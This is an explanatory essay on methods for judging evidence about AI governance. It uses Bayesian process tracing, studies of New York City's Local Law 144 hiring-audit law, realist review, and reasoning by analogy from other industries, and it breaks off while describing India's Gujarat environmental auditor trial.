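Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ the evidence. A probability of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose a researcher finds that the company's spending on safety tests rose, and judges this twice as likely if the law changed the company's behaviour as if it didn't. The odds double to 6 to 7, a probability of $6/13$, or about 0.46. Two more independent findings, each with the same modest ratio of 2, raise the odds to 12 to 7 (0.63) and then to 24 to 7 (0.77), which makes the hypothesis fairly likely.

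Evidence can fit a hypothesis and still make it less likely. Suppose the company issues a press release praising the audit law, and that companies have a 40 percent chance of doing so if the law worked and a 60 percent chance if they changed nothing. The likelihood ratio is then two thirds, and the release lowers the probability that the law worked from 0.30 to 0.22. A researcher who asks only whether the evidence fits the favoured explanation can easily miss this.

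The obvious objection is that nobody knows these ratios. If each of the three clues had a ratio of 1.5, the final probability would be 0.59, and if each had a ratio of 3, it would be 0.92. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, accept that researchers cannot specify the probabilities unambiguously. But they think writing them down is useful because it shows exactly where two scholars disagree. For example, one might think that companies often raise safety spending for commercial reasons, while the other thinks this is rare. They could then examine companies that no audit law covers.

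### Three reports from one source

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the hypothesis was true, one finding wouldn't make another more likely. Suppose a newspaper, a think tank and a parliamentary committee all report that the company changed its testing because of the law, but all three rely on the same interview with its compliance director. If the director was wrong, all three reports are too. Once the newspaper has printed the story, the other two would probably repeat it whether or not it was true.

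For two findings, the correct calculation is

$$LR(E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = LR(E_1) \times LR(E_2 \mid E_1)$$

where the last term is the likelihood ratio of the second finding for someone who already knows the first. For a pure repetition that term is 1. The three reports therefore leave the probability at 0.46, and a reader who counted them separately would wrongly arrive at 0.77. Partial overlap falls in between. If the committee also looked at some internal documents, its report might deserve a ratio of 1.3, which would bring the probability to about 0.53.

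This kind of double counting is a serious danger in AI policy because many reports draw on the same few incidents, company documents and expert groups. It also comes up repeatedly in the research on New York City's Local Law 144.

### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check its results every year for differences by sex and race. It must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

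The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women are selected, the women's impact ratio is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

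The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. That means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the public comments on the draft rules. The "substantially assist" wording stayed, as industry groups wanted, although civil society groups had warned that it would let employers declare themselves exempt.

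### Why a missing report proves so little

Four months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker would, for the study *Null Compliance*. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

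A missing report is almost no evidence that an employer was breaking the law. An exempt employer would have no report on its website, and neither would most violators. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, and we can't conclude that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance* and list seven possible reasons for finding no report. For instance, the employer may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report somewhere obscure.

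The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the search had missed, so even a trained searcher's failure to find a report did not mean that there was none. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, illustrates the general problem in its briefing on process tracing with the example of feeling for change in one's pocket. An empty pocket is strong evidence that there is no change, because a hand would almost certainly have found it. Finding nothing on a corporate website is weaker evidence, because a report there is easier to miss. Likewise, a lack of reported harm from an AI system is strong evidence that there was none only if any harm would very probably have been noticed and reported.

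### What the published audits contain

The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues did find contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, or employers may have published good results and hidden bad ones, since a bad ratio could invite a federal discrimination case far more expensive than the city's fine. Either would produce mostly favourable reports, so the small number of low ratios does little to show which explanation is right.

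Other evidence suggests that some employers hide poor audit results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

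A larger collection followed a year later, in *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every report available up to November 2024 and found 44. These covered 116 audits, since one report can deal with several tools or jobs. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This can be consistent with the earlier figure of nine in 386, or about 2 percent, because that figure counts low ratios and this one counts audits with at least one low ratio. The 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 percent of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one ($1 - 0.977^{30} \approx 0.50$). The number of ratios per audit varies, so this doesn't reconcile the studies exactly. Still, quoting only one of the two percentages could make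 the same software look either almost unbiased or biased more often than not.

The quality of the audits is a bigger problem than the choice of percentage. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the extreme case where all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if those applicants resembled the rest. The law also lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the software treats people.

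Gerchick and colleagues also found *silent duplicates* among the 44 reports, their term for reports from different employers that contain many identical numbers and seem to rest on the same analysis. The reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's software appear to be an example. This may be legal, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers. But if four reports share one analysis, they are one piece of evidence about the software, and they may provide almost no information about how each employer uses it.

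The studies also overlap. Wright et al. and Groves et al. both mention an early search that found 19 reports, but the teams shared two members, so their agreement on that number does not confirm it. The interviews in *Auditing Work* are a separate source, although most of the 17 interviewees sell audits or related services and have an interest in stricter rules.

### How the city enforced the law

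The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department.

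The department found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found 17, which is unusually informative because both teams looked at the same documents, so differences between the companies can't explain the gap. The Comptroller's staff may have been too strict, and the potential violations they found had not been proven. But according to DLA Piper, the department had skipped its own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office, so careless checking is the more likely explanation. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also describes "significant enforcement gaps", but it summarises the same audit, so it isn't additional evidence that enforcement was weak.

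The evidence for weak enforcement is still good because it comes from more than one source. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no enforcement action under the law. Together, the studies also establish that few employers visibly comply and that the law gives them wide discretion to decide whether it applies to them.

### Whether the audits reduce discrimination

Process tracing can go somewhat further, by testing the ways the law might have worked. The law certainly caused some audits, because Gerchick and colleagues counted only reports that refer to Local Law 144, and few of those would exist without it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York to comply. This is slightly weaker than smoking-gun evidence that the law changed behaviour, because saying so is also a convenient way for an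 employer to explain why it has no audit.

Supporters hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased software, which would push companies towards fairer tools. That requires applicants to find the reports and understand them. Students who had an hour of training and knew what to look for usually found nothing, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. The idea that informed applicants are driving improvement fails this hoop test about as clearly as social research allows.

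The law could also work by making employers afraid of enforcement by the city. The misrouted calls and the single violation count against this, but employers don't know how rarely the department finds a violation, and their lawyers may advise caution anyway.

The most promising way for the law to work is for an employer or vendor to see a bad audit result and fix the software. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law led clients to discuss and document their systems for the first time. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, with clients first insisting that they must have sent the wrong data. This suggests that companies can learn something new from audits, but not that they then changed their software.

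To find out, researchers would need to follow the same tool over time. Gerchick and colleagues tried this and found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier audit, while others used newer data. Most reports had no version number, so a better ratio could have come from better software, different applicants or a different choice of data. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", although auditors in the study said they would never do it.

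Even perfect impact ratios would not capture what happens when employers give up hiring software because of the law. Bias from software falls by definition, but people then make the decisions instead. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human reviewers, so nobody can tell whether applicants are better off. It is still unknown whether audits reduce discrimination where employers do carry them out. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. That could help, but the effect of the tools is a different question from the effect of auditing them.

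### Which cases get studied

A case study can be right about its own case and still mislead people about others, depending on how the researcher picked it. Imagine 100 AI developers, of which 20 have outside audits and 80 don't. Ten have a serious accident, and an inquiry into those ten finds that eight had no audit. Newspapers report that 80 percent of accidents happened at unaudited developers. But 80 percent of all the developers were unaudited, and the accident rate was 10 percent in both groups (two of the 20 audited developers and eight of the 80 others). The inquiry couldn't have found this because it examined only developers that had accidents.

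Choosing cases by outcome is sometimes reasonable. To find out why a particular model leaked private data, investigators have to study the leak, and they may well trace the cause correctly. But a collection of failures does not show how often something fails, and a feature the failures share did not necessarily cause them, because successful companies may share it too.

Publication makes the problem worse, because striking cases get more attention than dull ones. If 50 cities passed audit laws and five of the laws collapsed in scandal, most of the articles would be about those five. Agencies and companies, by contrast, tend to write up their own successes. A reader who sees only the published cases can't correct for these biases without knowing roughly how many others there are.

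Gerchick and colleagues began collecting reports on Local Law 144 as soon as it took effect, and Groves and colleagues started their interviews the same month, so neither team chose the law because it had turned out badly. They chose it because it was the first of its kind, which creates a different problem, since first attempts tend to be worse than later ones. An auditor quoted in *Auditing Work* compared the law to a first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but makes the later ones better.

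Defenders of case studies reply that a single case can be useful even if it isn't typical, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. For example, New York had a legal duty to publish audits, but the audits were scarce, hard to find and sometimes worthless. This shows that such a duty doesn't guarantee public and meaningful audits.

But few people in policy debates make such absolute claims. They say that audit laws tend to help, or help if somebody enforces them, and one disappointing law is compatible with both. A single case can still count against a weaker claim if the conditions were unusually favourable to it. New York was in some respects an easy test for audits. The auditors had to calculate a simple ratio with a well-known threshold, whereas an auditor of an advanced AI model might have to judge whether it could help someone make a weapon. If audits of the simple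 ratio were often uninformative, there is reason to worry about audits of advanced models.

In other respects New York was a hard test. The law let employers decide whether it covered them, created no central register of reports and relied on complaints that were mostly misdirected. A law that named the companies it covered and required them to send audits to a competent regulator would avoid those faults, so New York's experience is weak evidence that such a law would fail. To judge how far the case applies elsewhere, reviewers need to identify which features of the setting made the difference. Realist reviewers set out such claims as context-mechanism-outcome configurations.

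## Realist review and why results differ between settings

New York's audit law might have worked better if the city had named the employers it covered and checked their audits. That depends on how employers and auditors would have reacted. *Realist evaluation*, a method the British social scientists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out in a 1997 book, is meant to answer such questions. *Realist Evaluation* (Pawson and Tilley, 2004) argues that programmes, meaning planned attempts to change what people do, never work by themselves. They give people resources or reasons to act differently, and the result depends on what people do with these.

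Fluoride in tap water protects the teeth of everybody who drinks it, whatever they think about it, whereas a campaign for brushing twice a day works only on people who notice the advice, accept it and keep following it. Nearly all social policy is like the brushing campaign in that it depends on how people respond. So do AI audits, because a report on a dangerous model prevents nothing until somebody at the company acts on it.

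Pawson and Tilley doubt that policy research can copy drug trials. Drug researchers use placebos to remove the influence of patients' beliefs. In social policy, people's beliefs are part of how a measure works, so researchers who removed that influence would miss what they were trying to explain.

People's reactions can also change over time. When security cameras first appeared in town centres, they made young troublemakers nervous. Some later worked out how the cameras were operated and how long the police took to arrive, and a few staged fights on camera to waste police time. A study from the first year would have overstated the lasting effect. AI developers could similarly learn which tests auditors run and prepare their models for those tests alone.

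### Mechanisms, contexts and outcomes

A *programme theory* explains how a measure is supposed to produce its result. Most measures have several. Pawson and Tilley list six ways in which a breakfast club at a primary school might help children learn, such as giving hungry children energy or letting them get their gossip out of the way before lessons. They also list three ways it could backfire, such as giving pupils a place to plan mischief. An evaluator who only compares test scores before and after can't tell which of these happened.

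Each of these processes is a mechanism. The *context* is anything in the setting that affects whether a mechanism operates, and it can include much more than the place. Whether education helps prisoners stop offending may depend on whether they are tired of prison life, whether the prison's culture allows for learning, and whether they have a home and a chance of a job after release.

Realists combine these ideas in a *context-mechanism-outcome configuration*, which is a claim that in a given setting a measure triggers a given mechanism and so yields a given result. Two configurations for AI audits might be:

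- Where a regulator reads the audits and can fine companies, managers repair the faults that auditors find because they expect questions about them, and those faults harm fewer people.
- Where nobody reads the audits, managers choose the most lenient auditor because it saves trouble, and the faults remain.

The same audit law could have different effects in different countries, so the question "do audit laws work?" may have no single answer. Realist reviewers instead ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and how.

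Researchers can test rival mechanisms against each other. Suppose thefts fall after a car park installs cameras. The cameras may help the police catch thieves, or they may frighten thieves away. An evaluator can count the arrests that came from the footage and estimate how much of the fall they explain. If they explain little, deterrence looks more likely. But perhaps the cameras attracted more customers, and thieves stay away because people are always coming and going. In that case there should be fewer thefts at busy times than when the car park is full and nobody is about. Pawson and Tilley admit that there is always another possible explanation, and they advise ruling out as many as is practical.

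### The steps of a realist review

A *realist review*, also called a realist synthesis, applies this reasoning to existing studies. Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues described the procedure in *Realist review* (2005).

The reviewers begin by writing down the programme theory. They collect ideas about how the measure works from the officials who designed it, the people who carry it out and its opponents, then choose a few to test, because no review can cover them all. For an AI incident-reporting duty, they might test whether officials warn other developers about reported incidents, or whether companies take more care so that they have fewer incidents to report.

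Realist reviewers then search for evidence on each link in the theory. Unlike ordinary systematic reviewers, they follow leads instead of fixed search rules, and they look in other fields that use the same idea. For example, someone studying published hospital ratings can learn from published school results. In one review along these lines, 52 percent of the empirical studies came from following up references and 35 percent from searching databases. In principle the search ends when new sources add nothing to the explanation, though reviewers often run out of time or money sooner.

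Realist reviewers judge each source by its relevance to the theory under test and by whether it is rigorous enough to support the particular conclusion they want to draw from it. Suppose they want to know whether patients use published ratings to choose a hospital. A telephone survey shows what people say they do, a comprehension test shows whether they understand the ratings, and admissions records show whether patient numbers changed after publication. All three are flawed, but each covers some of the gaps in the others. Reviewers may use one finding from a study and ignore the rest. Evidence that would get GRADE's lowest rating on whether a measure saves lives can therefore still be good evidence about one step in how the measure is supposed to work.

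Next, the reviewers look for successes and failures to compare, and ask what differed between them. One example is property marking, in which householders put permanent tags on their valuables. Pawson and Tilley report that it reduces burglary best in small, well-defined communities where much of the property is marked and publicity persuades burglars that they are more likely to be caught. Even there, the effect is temporary. A city that handed out tags without the publicity would leave out much of what made the scheme work.

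Finally, the reviewers revise the theory to fit their findings. Their advice is conditional, along the lines of "in circumstances such as A, try B".

### Reporting standards and the contrast with meta-analysis

Because realist reviewers make so many choices, readers need to know what they chose and why. *RAMESES publication standards* (Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2013) lists 19 items that a report of a realist review should include. A panel of 37 people from six countries agreed on the list in three rounds of an online survey. Reviewers should explain why they used a realist approach, how they searched, how they decided what to include, what they changed along the way and how strong the evidence is for their explanations. They should also include a diagram showing how many documents they considered and excluded at each stage.

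Wong and colleagues reprint the abstract of a review of laws against smoking in cars that carry children as an example of good reporting. The reviewers used 99 articles to identify what threatens public health laws, such as weak public support and problems with enforcement. They found that smoke in a car can reach very hazardous levels, that smokers largely supported a ban, that the tobacco industry was unlikely to oppose one, and that claims that a ban would be unenforceable were unfounded. They then inferred what would happen if somebody proposed such a law in a place without one. A government considering an AI rule is in a similar position. However, the abstract doesn't estimate how much illness a ban would prevent.

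A review can meet all 19 standards and still be wrong, because describing a bad inference clearly doesn't correct it. In *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)*, Mukumbang, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) count 42 realist syntheses in health-related fields for 2013 and 194 for 2023. They argue that users of these reviews still lack an adequate tool for judging their quality, and they have started to develop one.

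A *meta-analysis* combines the numbers from several studies into an average effect. For example, it might find that family treatment for schizophrenia reduces the relative risk of relapse by 28 percent. Another team following the same protocol should get nearly the same figure. Pawson and colleagues accept that realist reviews are not reproducible in this way and will never produce a general effect size. A government therefore can't use a realist review alone to decide whether the benefits of a measure are worth its cost, but it might learn from one why the treatment helped in some clinics and not in others.

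A meta-analyst with enough studies can also compare groups of them, such as studies from countries with and without an active regulator. Pawson and Tilley concede that this answers a rather similar question to realist review, but they think realists have the advantage because policymakers can use an explanation more easily than a set of statistical interactions.

### Naming and shaming

One of the first realist reviews was about "naming and shaming", in which an authority publishes information about poor performers to make them improve. Pawson (2002), in *Evidence and Policy and Naming and Shaming*, examined six such initiatives to work out when shaming succeeds, and called the result an "embryonic" review. Pawson and colleagues then used hospital ratings and surgeons' report cards to set out the theory in detail. It has four steps:

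1. **Classification:** somebody measures performance accurately enough to tell good hospitals from bad ones.
2. **Disclosure:** the results reach the public.
3. **Sanction:** people act on the results. Regulators may supervise a bad hospital more closely, patients may go elsewhere, organisations that buy care may switch to a competitor, or bad publicity may shame the hospital.
4. **Response:** the hospital improves in order to escape the sanction.

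Any of these steps can fail. If ratings ignore how ill the patients were, good surgeons who take difficult cases will get worse ratings than they deserve. Hospitals may dispute the data, and newspapers may turn a report meant to encourage improvement into a story about disgrace. Hospitals may also improve their scores without improving care, for instance by putting all their effort into whatever the ratings measure.

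Megan's Law, which Pawson also reviewed, shows how much the disclosure step can vary. Under this American policy, officials notify a community when a released sex offender moves in, but they first have to decide how far the community extends. Pawson and Tilley report that some authorities used a fixed radius, while others judged by eye from a map. One official's county looked at how far the offender had to travel to buy cigarettes. Researchers who treated all of these as the same programme could easily find mixed results and not know why.

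Pawson and colleagues offer their account of hospital ratings as a set of theories to test, and do not report how often each step fails. They suggest a full review might find that the public mostly doesn't react. If so, publishing the ratings would have to work in some other way, perhaps through regulators or the hospital's own embarrassment.

### A realist review of AI in government

Realist synthesis is "rarely used in AI governance", according to Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*. An earlier realist review, *A Realist Perspective on AI-era Public Management* by Ojo, Ahmadi Zeleti and Mellouli, examined how AI projects in government achieve good results, so it is mainly about adopting AI. Gagua and colleagues deal more directly with governance tools, asking why similar attempts to make public bodies use AI responsibly succeed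 in some places and fail in others.

They searched one large database in March 2024 and found 1,301 documents. After reading 89 in full, they kept 21 empirical studies, nine of them from Scandinavia (including Finland). The studies described 75 interventions, of which 12 were policy or legal measures such as audits and impact assessments. The rest were internal arrangements such as training and ethics boards, ways of involving the public or staff, and technical measures such as tools that explain an AI system's output.

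For each intervention, the team recorded the context, the mechanism and the outcome. Audits appeared in three studies. In two, where regulation was stronger and the organisation had the capacity to respond, staff dealt with problems in advance and the audits supported accountability and fairness. In the third, where responsibility was fragmented, the audit became a formality that improved outward transparency but made nobody answerable. Impact assessments also brought some gains while officials were designing a system, but these faded once the organisation began to care more about completing the documents than acting on them.

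Other tools had mixed results too. Training helped some staff to interpret an AI system's output, but elsewhere it made staff rely on the system more and check it less. The ethics board of AuroraAI, a Finnish public-service project, brought different disciplines together and supported the use of anonymised data, but it started too late to have much influence. Across all 21 studies, the most commonly described intended result was transparency, with 26 instances, and the most commonly described unintended one was a failure of accountability, with 28. These counts don't measure how large or likely the results were.

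Gagua and colleagues conclude that three things explain much of the variation in results between settings. Interventions last when they become part of an organisation's daily routines. They tend to fail when technical staff hold all the power and people who know the field have little say. Transparency helps when people can understand the information and challenge the system, but otherwise it may encourage them to trust the system too much.

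The conclusion about routines is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The finding on audits comes from three studies in three countries that differed in many ways besides regulation and capacity. One of the mechanisms is "symbolic compliance", which nearly restates that the audit failed. To explain the failure, we would need to know why managers treated the audit as a formality. Perhaps their superiors rewarded them for filing the report and nobody asked about its contents.

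The original studies rarely named a mechanism, so Gagua and colleagues often had to infer one. They claim only that their explanations are plausible, and they acknowledge that unmeasured factors may account for some of the patterns. Their outcomes are mostly principles such as transparency and accountability, which a measure can promote without preventing any harm.

### The same chain for AI transparency

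A law that makes AI developers publish safety information depends on steps much like those for hospital ratings. The table lists each step and the evidence on it, including some from New York's Local Law 144.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tests or incident counts reflect real danger | The developer picks tests it will pass | Gagua and colleagues found cases in which developers defined what audits and impact assessments covered; many New York audits lacked data on applicants |
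| Disclosure | The results reach people who could use them | Companies decide that they are exempt, or publish where nobody looks | Researchers found few of New York's audits |
| Outside pressure | Regulators, customers or investors understand the results and act | Nobody reads them, or the mere existence of a report reassures people | Trained students in New York struggled to find audits; Gagua and colleagues found that information people couldn't interpret tended to make them rely on AI too much |
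| Repair | The developer makes the system safer | The developer improves the score and leaves the danger | Almost none |

The evidence on the first three steps is mostly about failure, and it comes from employers and public agencies. There is hardly any evidence on repair, the step that determines whether harm falls. Under a reporting duty like California's, the readers are officials, who are paid to read the reports, rather than customers. That should make the outside-pressure step more reliable, but only if the officials have the expertise and power to respond.

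Publication might also work before anybody reads the results, because a developer that fears a bad report may look for faults and fix them in advance. In that case, a study of readers would miss the main effect, and researchers should look for repairs made in the months before the first report is due. The effect might not last, though, because developers may stop worrying about the reports if they learn that nobody reads them, just as some young people stopped worrying about the cameras.

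### Explanations fitted after the fact

The most serious objection to realist review is that someone who already knows the results can nearly always find a context that seems to explain them. Suppose audits worked in two studies and failed in a third, as in Gagua and colleagues' review. The reviewers note 12 features of each setting, all unrelated to success. Each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each setting, independently of the others. A given feature then has a 1 in 4 chance of separating the successes from the failure perfectly, by being present in both successes and absent from the failure, or the reverse. On average, three of the 12 features will do this, and the chance that at least one will is about 97 percent ($1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 0.97$). The reviewers could probably give a convincing explanation of why any of those features mattered.

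Realists can reply that such an explanation is a hypothesis to test on other cases. If the reviewers choose their feature first and then correctly predict whether each of five new audits will succeed, luck is a poor explanation, because guessing by coin toss would get all five right only one time in 32. Pawson and Tilley want each evaluation to test and refine the theories of earlier ones, though they accept that no test can prove a theory.

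This is a good answer if somebody runs the later tests. Gagua and colleagues don't describe a programme theory that they set out to test. They built their configurations from themes they coded in the 21 studies, so those studies can't also serve as an independent check.

Another objection is that two teams may review the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Pawson and colleagues accept this, and say that readers should judge a review by the reasoning that leads from the studies to its conclusions. GRADE panels also rely on judgement, but they share a fixed set of questions. A commissioner worried about this could pay two teams to work separately and see which findings both reach.

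It can also be hard to tell a context from a mechanism. Gagua and colleagues say that they were sometimes unsure which one a passage described. They classify government policy and regulation as part of the context, whereas Ojo and colleagues put them among the mechanisms that help organisations to adopt AI. Pawson and Tilley's definitions help somewhat. Under these, a strict regulator is part of the context, and a manager's decision to fix a fault because the regulator might ask about it is the mechanism. The labels matter little if both reviews lead to the same prediction, but more when a government wants to know whether it can create a condition or has to wait for it.

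Policymakers may also find the results too conditional to use. Pawson and Tilley admit this with some humour in a list of officials' questions and realist answers. The realist answers "Does that intervention work?" by saying that it depends on the conditions, and replies "Sorry, not in all honesty" to an official who wants results before the next spending round. Pawson and Tilley compare a good review to the Highway Code, the British rules for road users, which warns people of dangers but doesn't tell them where to drive.

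Realist review is useful to a government that has already chosen a tool and wants to design it well. If audits seem to work only where a regulator follows them up, a legislature can pay for a regulator to do so. Realist review is much less useful to a legislature choosing between audits and licences, because it gives no estimate of how much harm either would prevent. The legislature has to vote even when the result does depend on the setting.

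### When a programme theory has failed

Realist reviewers could answer much of this criticism by saying beforehand what would show their theory is wrong. A theory fails if one of its necessary steps doesn't happen. Suppose a government expects published safety reports to work by driving customers away from dangerous models. If hardly any customers have heard of the reports, the theory is wrong even if models become safer. The reports may still be useful for another reason.

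A theory also fails if the result doesn't depend on the context in the way the theory predicts. Suppose reviewers think that audits lead to repairs only when a regulator checks them. They could write down what counts as a check and how soon a repair should follow, then look at cases they haven't seen. If companies repair just as many faults where no regulator checks, repairs don't depend on the regulator's checks.

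Reviewers can always save a theory by adding another condition. If audits fail despite an active regulator, they might say the regulator lacked technical staff. If audits fail again where the regulator has technical staff, they might blame the company's culture. Either explanation could be true, but reviewers who add a condition after every failure never make a prediction that could prove the theory wrong. They should test the new condition on further cases before recommending it. With so few AI rules in force, many of those cases will have to come from other industries.

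## Borrowing evidence from other industries

Supporters of incident reporting for AI often point to aviation, where airlines report near misses, and accidents have become rare. This is an argument by analogy, which uses a familiar case (the *source*) to predict what will happen in a less familiar one (the *target*). Most arguments for AI governance tools include an analogy because researchers have tested few of the tools on AI.

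### When similarities count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic pattern of an argument by analogy. The source resembles the target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. For example, aviation and AI both involve complex technology in which disasters are rare and small failures are common. Reporting small failures made flying safer, so it should make AI safer too.

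Bad arguments fit this pattern as easily as good ones. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons, and concluded that they might well be inhabited. These similarities could justify looking for life on Mars, but not expecting to find it. Many analogies in AI policy similarly show that a tool deserves a closer look, but people quote them as if they showed that it works.

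Demanding more similarities and fewer differences doesn't make an analogy more reliable, because many similarities are irrelevant and some even count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but life was more likely then because cold makes life harder.

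The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that an analogy also depends on relations within each case. The shared features must be causally connected to the result in the source case, and the target case must not be known to lack any feature essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. On Hesse's account, they had to give up the analogy when they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

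Hesse's causal condition is a bit too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha's 2010 account is less strict. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the result, and reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

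Under Bartha's conditions, the aviation argument still needs an account of how reporting made flying safer, perhaps because airlines learned of faults in aircraft that they all flew. It also needs a reason to think that AI developers could learn from each other's faults in the same way. The philosopher John Norton argues that the strength of an analogy depends entirely on facts about the particular cases, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula for judging analogies.

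### The extrapolator's circle

A researcher seems to need to know how audits work in AI before concluding that they work as they do in another industry. But a researcher who already knew how audits work in AI wouldn't need evidence from the other industry. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

Steel replied in a 2008 book that researchers can compare the two cases at a few stages of the mechanism without knowing the final result in the target. They should choose the stages where the cases are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Feeding it to people to find out which animal they resemble would be unethical, but scientists could study how the liver processes it. Human livers turned out to resemble rat livers at the stage where rats and mice differ most, which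 was good evidence that aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

A researcher could do something similar for incident reporting. Airlines and AI developers can probably both fill in a form, so that stage needs little comparison. They may differ more in how they notice incidents and fix faults, and researchers could study both stages now. Two aircraft that nearly collide are hard to miss, whereas a chatbot that helps a criminal may leave no obvious sign. An airline can replace a faulty part, but an AI developer may not know which part of a model causes the problem.

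Steel's method works only if we understand the mechanism in the source and know which of its stages matter, which is easier for liver chemistry than for a law. People can also respond to a law in ways that didn't occur in the source, such as moving their business abroad, and a comparison of known stages would miss these responses.

### Support factors

Cartwright focuses on support factors, the conditions a measure needs to work. A match, for example, lights only if there is oxygen. Someone who has seen matches light indoors and wants to know if they will light outdoors needs to know whether there is oxygen there, and can ignore most other differences between the two places.

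Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss the example of class sizes in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). In the 1980s a large randomised trial in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996 and got disappointing results. Tennessee had run its trial in schools with enough space and enough qualified teachers. California needed thousands of extra teachers almost at once and hired many who weren't fully qualified, and some schools turned other rooms into classrooms. The trial's result was correct, but it depended on some conditions that California lacked.

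How alike two places look therefore doesn't determine whether a measure suits both. This matters for audits, where the best experimental evidence comes from textile factories in India.

### The Gujarat auditor trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was meant to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. The safeguards on paper were that auditors had to be certified, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

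Almost nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, which was usually less than the measurements alone would have cost. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform together with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones for two years. The new rules had four parts:

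- The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

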